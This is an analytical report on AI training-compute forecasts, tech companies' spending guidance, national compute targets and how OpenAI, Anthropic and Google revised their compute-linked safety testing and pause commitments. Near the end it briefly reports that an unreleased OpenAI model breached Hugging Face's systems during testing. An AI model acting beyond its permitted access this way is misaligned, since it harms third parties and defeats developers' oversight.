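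We can compare these rates by projecting each one forward from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, to GPT-4 and Grok 4. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Forecast | Evidence | Prediction | Implied FLOP, March 2023 (GPT-4) | Implied FLOP, July 2025 (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 systems | Doubling every 3.4 months | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁸ |
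| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Prices and chip supply | OpenAI's trend breaks by early 2025 | No figure | No figure |
| *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, 2022, ordinary models | 72 systems | Doubling every 5.7 months | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| The same study, largest models | 16 systems | Doubling every 9.9 months | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable and frontier models to May 2024 | 4- to 5-fold growth a year | 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ to 1 × 10²⁷ |
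| **Outcome, as estimated by Epoch AI** | | | **2 × 10²⁵** | **5 × 10²⁶** |

OpenAI's rate predicts 14 times too much training compute for GPT-4 and more than 150 times too much for Grok 4. The rate for the largest models in 2022 gives predictions that are too low by factors of about 6 and 23. The rate for ordinary models predicts both almost exactly, but this is partly luck, since GPT-4 and Grok 4 were much larger than ordinary models.

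Epoch AI's match with GPT-4 is weak evidence because GPT-4 was already in its data. If Epoch AI had used only models released before GPT-3, it would have found growth rates from about 3 to 7 times a year. Grok 4 is a fairer test. Google's Gemini Ultra took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from there gives 4.5 to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, and Grok 4 falls inside that range. In the terms used for targets, this forecast was "honoured" up to that date.

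The history also shows that a bad forecast can lead to a cap too high to slow growth. Suppose a government in 2018 had taken OpenAI's trend as the baseline and capped growth in the largest runs at fivefold a year. Frontier compute grew more slowly than that without any cap, although the limit would have looked severe at the time because it was half the rate of OpenAI's trend.

Growth could slow again if training runs stop getting longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2020, and runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. If run length stopped increasing and developers added chips no faster than before, compute would grow roughly threefold a year instead of 4.8-fold. Developers could avoid this by building bigger clusters sooner or by spreading one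 run across several sites, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

The clearest departure from the trend at a single company was OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But its final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

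Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop mainly to a change in training methods. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training so effective that developers could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and still $2 million on post-training.

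The new methods let OpenAI use less compute, but applying them to a model as big as GPT-4.5 could have produced something better still. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI didn't have time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments, and each one is slower and more expensive to run. It also needs high-quality training tasks, which people have to design and collect. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models had been consistently better at coding, and people had expected a "GPT-5" since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at that model. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer that OpenAI probably regarded GPT-4.5's coding as a disaster, because a smaller Anthropic model did better.

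OpenAI may also have wanted a smaller model because it is cheaper to run. Epoch AI gives this explanation less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a small one.

None of this contradicts the industry trend in the table, because Epoch AI defines the frontier as the models with the most training compute, which are not always the most capable. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant 56 times as much. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth ranked high in training compute but did not clearly beat rivals' best models on benchmarks. A forecast of "frontier" compute can therefore be accurate for the models with the most compute even if it is badly wrong for the most capable ones.

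It is also unclear what counts as part of a training run. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. If OpenAI did this for GPT-5, including that compute could reverse the comparison with GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the departure would be temporary. Developers could get large gains from expanding post-training while it was a small part of total training compute, but by one estimate they were expanding it tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon use as much compute as pre-training, and each further increase would require a much larger total. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use much more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless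 a shortage of good data or training tasks prevented it.

### What can be known about 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with test scores and credits advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. The public evidence about the model's size consists of chip counts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors used for most AI training), according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Calculating training compute from a chip count also requires the length of the run and the utilisation rate.

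Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's training run at 90 to 120 days, without citing a source. With that duration, OpenAI's 2018 method gives a very rough estimate of the training compute. Each Nvidia Blackwell chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. If 100,000 chips worked at 33% of that speed throughout, they did 6 to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise and about twice as fast, the total would be roughly double.

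On these assumptions, Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 was probably correct. Epoch had estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5 at slightly below Grok 4's $500 million, and the low end of Astra's estimated cost is about that level. But OpenAI's training compute seems to have grown more slowly since GPT-4 than the industry trend. It rose from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 to between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026, growing about 2.7 to 3.6 times a year. At four times a year, it would have reached 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

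This calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Brockman's figure is a minimum, the duration is unconfirmed, and OpenAI may have used more compute to train a model it hasn't released. For other closed models of 2026, even this much information is hard to find. Epoch AI's summary still named Grok 4 as the largest known run in July 2026, a year after the model's release. Larger runs have probably taken place, but outsiders can't place them on the trend line.

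The announced plans don't settle the matter either. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, foresees 400,000 GPUs for OpenAI's next model. If that run lasted as long as Astra's and used the same kind of chip, it would take four times as much compute. The annual growth factor would depend on when the run happened, and Infobae notes that Huang gave no start date. A run in September 2027 would mean fourfold annual growth, while one in September 2028 would mean only twofold annual growth.

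### Projections made for governments

Governments have mostly adopted the same extrapolations. The interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review commissioned by governments, projected in 2024 that by the end of 2026 some models would use 40 to 100 times as much training compute as the largest of 2023, if trends continued. The full edition of January 2025 raised this to roughly 100 times and added a projection of 10,000 times by 2030. Reaching 100 times by 2026 requires growth of 4.6-fold a year from 2023, close to Epoch AI's figure. Reaching 10,000 times by 2030 then requires only 3.2-fold a year, so the 2030 projection already includes a slowdown. The 2026 edition considers slower, steady and much faster AI progress all plausible up to 2030.

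Whether the projection for 2026 comes true depends on which 2023 model is the starting point. A 100-fold increase over Gemini Ultra means 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4 reached only a tenth of that, and the rough range for GPT-6 Astra also falls well short. In mid-2025, however, Grok 4 had already reached 50 times the 10²⁵ FLOP reported for Inflection-2, which is within the interim edition's range. A government that wanted to use such a projection as a target would have to specify the starting model and the compute estimate used for it.

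Other projections for regulators use effective compute, which counts efficiency gains as well as raw compute. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought effective compute could reach about a million times the amount used for GPT-4 (CNAS, 2024). It thought private companies could pay for this without government help or fundamental breakthroughs in chips, although the date was uncertain. If raw compute grew fivefold and efficiency threefold every year, reaching that level would take about five years from GPT-4's release, until early 2028. With fourfold and twofold growth, it would take until late 2029. The projection cannot yet be tested because nobody can measure the efficiency gains inside closed laboratories well enough.

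### Legal thresholds as forecasts

Rules that set a fixed compute threshold also rely on a forecast of how many models will exceed it, though the text rarely states one. Growth in compute can quickly make that forecast wrong. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

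When EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, GPT-4's training compute was about twice the Act's threshold and Gemini Ultra's was about five times the threshold. If the largest training runs grow 4- to 5-fold a year, they grow tenfold every 17 to 20 months. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier would be a tenth of the compute of the largest runs in less than two years, and many companies besides the leaders could reach it.

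In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. They expect the number of new models crossing each threshold to rise every year. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified just over 30 publicly announced models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 13 a year since GPT-4. Reaching even the bottom of the forecast range would take about 21 a year from then on. The true count may be higher than Epoch AI's, because developers don't announce every model or always publish the compute used to train it.

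One alternative is to define the threshold relative to the largest run so far. If the rule covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, Kumar and Manning expect it to catch a nearly constant 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Such a rule needs a reliable figure for the largest run, but there hasn't been a public one since Grok 4.

The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to amend the compute threshold as technology changes, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 left it at 10²⁵ FLOP. Growth in compute is a reason to raise the threshold, since otherwise it will cover models far behind the frontier. But better post-training, as used for GPT-5, is a reason to lower it. If post-training cuts the pre-training compute needed by a factor of ten, a developer could match a model that once took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with little more than 5 × 10²⁴ and stay below the threshold.

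## What became of published plans to build more compute?

Build-out plans are easier to check than most compute targets because companies that build data centres publish spending plans, update them in public and later report what they spent. The largest builders have mostly spent what they announced or more. OpenAI's plans are harder to judge because it is a private company and some of its figures come from documents it never published. Governments set targets over longer periods, and most of these aren't due yet.

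### OpenAI's changing total

In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030 and presented this as a more moderate target. A presentation OpenAI prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

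| Date of figure | Amount | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about $1.4 trillion | Eight years | Altman's public statement |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | To 2030 | OpenAI's statement to investors |
| Early 2026 | $665 billion | To 2030 | Internal documents reported by The Information |
| July 2026 | about $856 billion | 2026–2030 | Presentation seen by the Financial Times |

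A press report in July gave another figure, about $750 billion. OpenAI declined to comment on the Financial Times figures, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030*.

The totals may not cover the same costs. Stan points out that the February figure was for "compute" and the July figure for computing power and infrastructure, so part of the 43% increase could come from a change in definition. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* describes the $665 billion as the cost of training and running models. That figure dates from the same quarter as the $600 billion, so the $65 billion gap also suggests different definitions.

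The February figure may not have been a cut either. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If that grew 45% a year, annual spending would reach about $220 billion in 2030, and the total by the end of that year would be about $600 billion. Three more years at just under $270 billion each would bring the eight-year total to $1.4 trillion.

Even the highest of the figures to 2030 implies that spending growth will slow. OpenAI's spending has recently tripled each year. To spend a total of $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, starting with $50 billion in 2026, it would have to increase its spending by only about 65% a year. If a dollar continues to buy 49% more chip performance every year, spending growth of 45% to 65% would increase OpenAI's compute by a factor of 2.2 to 2.5 a year.

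OpenAI has revised its cash forecasts often, which is a reason not to rely on any single version. For 2026 to 2030, the yearly figures in The Decoder add up to a surplus of $14 billion in the early 2025 forecast, a deficit of $69 billion in that autumn's and a deficit of $179 billion in the early 2026 one. Stan reports a deficit of about $305 billion in the May 2026 version and $278 billion in the July version. The deficit could shrink while the compute bill rose because OpenAI's partners finance much of the construction.

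The $1.4 trillion plan counts as "revised", since OpenAI openly gave investors a different target. It is too early to judge the $600 billion target, which runs to 2030 and which OpenAI hasn't publicly replaced with the larger number. One of Altman's aims is "untestable" because it has no date. The Financial Express' *Meta forecasts bigger capital costs in 2026* reports that he would "eventually" like OpenAI to add a gigawatt of compute every week, which would cost over $2 trillion a year at the article's price of more than $40 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's computers drew 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025.

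### Four companies that report every quarter

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft publish guidance on capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. In October 2025, Alphabet and Amazon raised their plans for the year, as reported in Reporter.gr's *Κύμα δαπανών χωρίς προηγούμενο*. Meta raised only the bottom of its range, which had been $66 billion to $72 billion according to KPRC's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025).

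| Company | Earlier 2025 guidance | October 2025 guidance | Spent in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $75–85 billion | $91–93 billion | $91.4 billion |
| Amazon | $118 billion | $125 billion | $128 billion |
| Meta | $66–72 billion | $70–72 billion | $72.2 billion |

All three companies met or slightly exceeded their October guidance. That is weak evidence of good planning, because the year had only two months left. Alphabet's earlier guidance was a better test, and the company exceeded the top of that range by more than $6 billion. Microsoft isn't in the table because its guidance covers a fiscal year ending in June.

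By April 2026 the four companies planned to spend up to $725 billion that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Banker.bg's *Технологичните компании ще похарчат 725 млрд. долара за изкуствен интелект* (2026) compares this with $410 billion in 2025, a 77% increase. Three of the four then raised their guidance, while Microsoft lowered its guidance twice.

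| Company | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Meta | $125–145 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $190 billion | $175 billion | $170 billion |

Each company gave reasons, and not all of them involve more compute. Alphabet's finance chief said demand still exceeded capacity and new capacity had arrived faster than expected, according to Investor.bg's *Целта на Alphabet за разходи за 205 млрд. долара подхрани опасенията*. Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations* attributes Amazon's 10% increase to limited supplies of memory chips. If the prices of everything Amazon buys had risen by 10%, the extra $20 billion would have bought no additional computers. Business Standard also links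 part of Meta's April increase to higher component prices.

Microsoft first cut its capital expenditure forecast, by $15 billion, because of an accounting change, and its investment plans stayed the same. According to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results*, the company extended the estimated useful life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. Under American accounting rules, a lease usually counts as a purchase if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and companies often use 75% as the cut-off. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as ordinary rent, which is outside capital expenditure.

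The second cut reflected a real delay. According to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*, some of the AI computing capacity that Microsoft rents from other providers was arriving late. The company moved $5 billion out of its 2026 forecast and expects spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027.

The tops of the ranges totaled $740 billion in October, up from $725 billion in April. Without Microsoft's accounting change, the October total would have been about $755 billion.

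The companies will meet these figures only if they spend unusually heavily in the fourth quarter. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter and must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Meta's quarterly figures, including those in Meta (2026), add up to about $86 billion for the first nine months. To reach the bottom of its range, it must spend $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 41% more than in the third.

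Amazon seems more likely to overshoot. It spent about $211 billion on property and equipment in the 12 months to September, based on the cash-flow figures in Amazon (2026). To finish the calendar year at its forecast of $220 billion, it can spend only about $9 billion more in the fourth quarter than in the same quarter of 2025. It spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter alone, according to 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Unless more than half of its 2025 spending fell in the last three months of that year, it would have to cut back sharply to meet the forecast. However, at the end of October Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, still expected $220 billion for the year, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

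These plans are also partly reversible. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said the company could slow its purchases of servers, its largest cost, and stagger data centre construction if demand changed. Long contracts reduce that freedom. Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

### Why spending revisions come with explanations

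Capital spending guidance is no more binding than a typical policy pledge. Meta (2026) calls the forward-looking statements in its July results "only predictions" and says it has no obligation to update them. It still updates its capital spending range in quarterly results and prints the previous range beside the new one.

Public companies have practical reasons to do this. Their guidance has a unit and an end date, and they must later report what they spent. Auditors check the annual accounts, though usually not the quarterly figures. Analysts can ask about any change on the quarterly call, and investors can sell their shares if they dislike the answer. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% after its October results, when it also said spending would rise significantly in 2027. However, CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* also mentions disappointing revenue and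 profit.

Most pledges about AI policy lack this routine. For example, OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to safety research, but outsiders could not look up the result in any published accounts. A developer could make its compute ceiling equally easy to follow by using the same format: the old figure, the new figure, the reason for the change and the amount used so far.

The routine still has gaps. Auditors check the amounts a company spent, not whether the finance chief gave the true reason for a new forecast. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* leaves guidance to the earnings call, so anyone who reads only the written results will miss it. An accounting change can also make spending figures hard to compare over time. Microsoft had $329.1 billion of data-centre leases that hadn't started by mid-2026, according to CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise*. If many of them count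 as rent, the company's compute could grow much faster than its reported capital spending.

### From dollars to a training run

Even a well-explained spending figure is a poor guide to the size of any training run. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites, and much of the rest pays for servers that other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent. Adding Amazon's capital spending to Anthropic's compute budget can therefore count the same chips twice.

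OpenAI's figures are closer to a measure of training spending, but they still cover far more than the largest runs. The Decoder reports that nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion total is for training. If "training" means all research compute, and final runs take the same 9.6% share that Denain and Wu estimated for 2024, only about $42 billion would go to final runs. OpenAI could divide that among a few very large models or dozens of smaller ones. It could also move money from experiments to a final run without changing the total.

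Executives occasionally give more direct information. Jassy said Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which is roughly 2.3 million a year. Converting this to FLOP would require knowing the mix of chip types and how heavily customers use them. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in July that Google was devoting a significant part of its computing resources to training Gemini 4, but gave no amount.

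### National targets

Governments set capacity targets for whole countries, and these grow much more slowly than frontier training compute.

| Target | Growth factor implied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| China: more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025 | about 1.14 from the end of 2023 | Probably honoured |
| UK: at least 20 times the public AI compute by 2030 | about 1.8 | Not yet due |
| UK: an exascale supercomputer in Edinburgh | None | Revised |
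| EU: at least triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years | 1.17 to 1.25 | Not yet due |

China's target, stated in EFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations per second), comes from an action plan that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and five other government bodies published in October 2023. Chinese planners distinguish "binding" targets, which officials must deliver, from "expected" targets, which the state leaves mainly to companies and markets. Capacity goals like this one are normally "expected" targets, so officials face less pressure to meet them than to meet a pollution limit, for example.

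The ministry reported 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, so the country needed only 7% more in the final year. In mid-2025 it reported 788 EFLOPS of "intelligent" computing power, the kind used for AI. That figure is more than double the target but can't be compared with it, because the ministry had changed the unit from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise and much faster on AI chips. A year-end total in the original unit would settle whether China met its goal. Even that total would be a poor guide to the compute available for one large model, because it covers the whole country and includes ordinary servers.

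The UK's twentyfold target dates from the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and covers the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers. That July, the government's Compute Roadmap restated the target as 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030, measured in low-precision arithmetic. The machine planned for Edinburgh is usually described as "exascale", which refers to 64-bit arithmetic, so the two figures can't be added together.

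Public plans can also change easily, as the Edinburgh machine shows. In August 2024 a newly elected government withdrew the £800 million planned for it, saying the previous government had never provided the money. In June 2025 the same government committed up to £750 million to a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Because the government explained both decisions, the plan counts as revised rather than ignored, but researchers lost most of a year.

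The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 set out an aim to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Operators usually measure capacity in electrical power, so with newer chips Europe's computing power could triple well before its data-centre capacity does. The deadline is also ambiguous, because a tripling in 2032 would meet the seven-year deadline but miss the five-year one by two years.

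### Chips, power and grid connections

An announced budget adds compute only when suppliers deliver the chips and a site has the electricity to run them. Chips also cost more when they are scarce, so a company can exceed its spending target and still get less compute than it planned.

Electricity supply is harder to speed up with money. Mint reports that power shortages and local opposition have held up several AI data centres. A new site often needs a new grid connection and sometimes new transmission lines. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that these lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies. A company has to arrange power years before it knows how much demand there will be, though it can wait until then to order servers.

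These limits affect some builders more than others. CNA reported in October that shortages of advanced chips and data-centre power persisted across the industry, but that Alphabet's own chips helped it expand its services. A developer with priority access to chips or spare power at an existing site can grow much faster than the industry average.

Supply limits also affect how much difference a voluntary ceiling would make. The four large companies' 2026 budgets are about 1.8 times what they spent in 2025. If a dollar buys 49% more chip performance than a year earlier, they can buy about 2.7 times as much performance, or less if memory prices keep rising. A ceiling of fourfold annual growth in each company's purchases of computing power would not limit a company near that average. The same ceiling on the largest training run could still limit a developer, because developers can give a single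 run a larger share of the chips they already have.

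## What happened to safety promises that were tied to compute?

Companies usually publish the old figure beside the new one when they change their capital spending plans, but they have been less consistent with safety promises tied to compute. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each promised to repeat their safety tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown by a set factor. OpenAI and Google removed the factor in 2025 with little explanation. Anthropic disclosed its shortfalls and gave reasons for its changes, but in February 2026 it weakened a more important promise, to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate.

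### How the testing intervals worked

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Models keep improving during training, so test results can become outdated. The developers therefore promised to test again after effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) had grown by a certain amount.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the shortest compute interval between safety tests. The company would test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough had occurred. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning (further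 training of an existing model) and better tools. Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, used softer wording. Google was "aiming to" test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning.

None of these intervals limited growth. A developer could increase effective compute 100-fold in a year if it ran the tests on time. Faster growth meant more frequent tests. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it doubles every 3.1 months, quadruples every 6.1 months and grows sixfold every 7.9 months. At 50-fold a year, those times fall to 2.1, 4.3 and 5.5 months. The promises could slow a developer only indirectly, when a test revealed a dangerous ability for which the developer had no adequate safeguards.

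A test also has to give its warning early, because the model will keep growing until the next one. Google planned to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, and to get a warning before a model came within a sixfold increase of a dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, so the warning must come by 100 units. If Google tests at 99 units and gets no warning, the next test is due at 594 units, just below the dangerous level. Anthropic combined the same sixfold buffer with a fourfold testing interval, so its next test would come at 396 units, which left some room for a late test or a slow response.

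Linking tests to compute has an advantage over a fixed calendar when progress speeds up. In six months, effective compute grows 3.9-fold at the slower rate above. At the faster rate it grows 7.1-fold, which exceeds the buffer.

Outsiders can't tell when a test tied to effective compute is due. Google defined effective compute as a measure of performance that combines model size, data, algorithms and compute, and estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. A developer must estimate its own efficiency gains to calculate effective compute, so whether it tested on time is "untestable" unless it reports the result, as Anthropic once did.

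### Three days late

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its policy in the first year. Anthropic (2026), the company's running log of policy changes, lists four shortfalls:

- Anthropic finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing a model's autonomy, without updating the policy.
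- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area of risk, Anthropic hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

The late tests matter least, and the missing buffer is more serious because a fourfold interval is safe only if the developer knows roughly how far the model is from danger. Anthropic said its methods couldn't predict that distance with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk from all four shortfalls to be minimal. A member of its staff later acknowledged that the tests had significantly understated what the models could do, but said the models were far enough below the danger levels that this didn't matter.

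Anthropic's new policy kept the trigger of a fourfold increase in compute but extended the calendar interval from three months to six, to avoid rushed tests. One critic objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, and wanted a firm commitment to one at least every six months. The change still counts as "revised" because Anthropic published the old and new intervals, its reason for the change, and the fact that it had missed a deadline by three days, which nobody outside the company would otherwise have known.

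### What later versions kept and removed

| Policy | When the developer tests again | Change from the previous version | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | After a more than twofold increase in effective compute or a major breakthrough | First version | To catch any non-trivial change in capability |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before releases that could plausibly reach a danger level; during development if forecasts justify it | Removed the twofold trigger | None for the removal |
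| Anthropic, September 2023 | After a fourfold increase, and every three months | First version | To catch growth during training and later improvements |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a fourfold increase or six months | Kept the factor, doubled the calendar interval | To avoid rushed tests |
| Anthropic, March and May 2025 | No change to the interval announced | Kept | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports covering all deployed models | Rewrote the policy around these reports | Thresholds had proved hard to judge |
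| Google, May 2024 | After a sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning | First version | To give warning before a danger level |
| Google, February 2025 | "Regularly" | Removed the sixfold interval | None in the section on testing |
| Google, September 2025 | At a model's first external release, then after a material gain in capability | Replaced "regularly" with specific events | A gain in capability may change the risk |
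| Google, April 2026 | As before, but after a gain only if it could undermine the earlier safety judgement | Narrowed the trigger for later versions of a model | None in the section on testing |

OpenAI's change comes closest to "ignored". The change log in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists twelve key changes but leaves out the end of the twofold trigger. It does openly include giving less priority to safety drills, which the 2023 draft had called for at least once a year.

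Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI gives a possible reason. It said that advances in reasoning had unlocked new abilities with less training than before, so it could release better models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. This is a fair objection to using raw compute as a trigger, since GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4.5 despite a smaller final training run. In principle, effective compute accounts for better methods, but a developer may recognise the gain from them only after testing the model.

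The new rules are broader in some respects, covering AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally and small updates that unexpectedly make a model more capable. But OpenAI now commits to testing a model partway through development only if its own forecasts suggest a severe risk before release.

A 2026 incident showed why the period before release matters. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach happened during testing, so more frequent tests alone wouldn't have prevented it.

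OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level, at which it requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The company was still rewriting the framework and had slowed some training in the meantime. It now wants stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training, which partly restores the emphasis of the 2023 draft.

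Google's sixfold testing interval may never have operated as written. Google aimed to put its first framework into practice by early 2025, but on 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) replaced the interval with a promise to test its most powerful models "regularly". In 2024 Google had also said that if safeguards weren't ready, it "would" put deployment or development on hold or add further protocols, such as more precise tests. In 2025 it said only that its response "may" include a hold.

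Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was more specific about timing, saying that Google would assess a new frontier model at its first external release, and later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a second condition for later versions, which is that Google must also believe the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk. It also introduces a set of earlier warning levels and stronger security against insiders.

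*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research group GovAI, mostly welcomes these additions. It mainly criticises Google for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. An auditor could at least have checked a sixfold interval, whereas whether a gain is "material" depends on who is judging it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Besides setting testing intervals, Anthropic's policy originally committed the company to pause training if its ability to train stronger models outran its ability to make them safe, until its safeguards caught up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the pause depend on competitors. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them.

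Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the paused company would lose its ability to do useful safety research on leading models. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that it could not meet some of the strictest security standards alone.

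Another reason was that capability thresholds had become hard to judge. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to explain formally how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

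The same evidence can support a less favourable reading, in which Anthropic relaxed its rules just as they were about to become burdensome. It had done so on a smaller scale in May 2025, when it amended a footnote so that its "ASL-3" security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic described the amendment as a minor revision.

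Critics of version 3.0 could accept that pausing would set a company back against its competitors and still object to the new condition. A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close, because a company with a comfortable lead can pause without one. Chris Painter of METR found Anthropic's change understandable but worried that, with gradual assessments replacing clear thresholds, danger could rise slowly without any single moment that triggered an alarm.

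The disagreement depends on what one company pausing alone would achieve. The pause would reduce risk very little if rivals took over the company's customers and researchers, but it could reduce risk considerably if it persuaded a government to act or another developer to slow down. There is no direct evidence either way, because Anthropic is not known to have paused training under the old clause.

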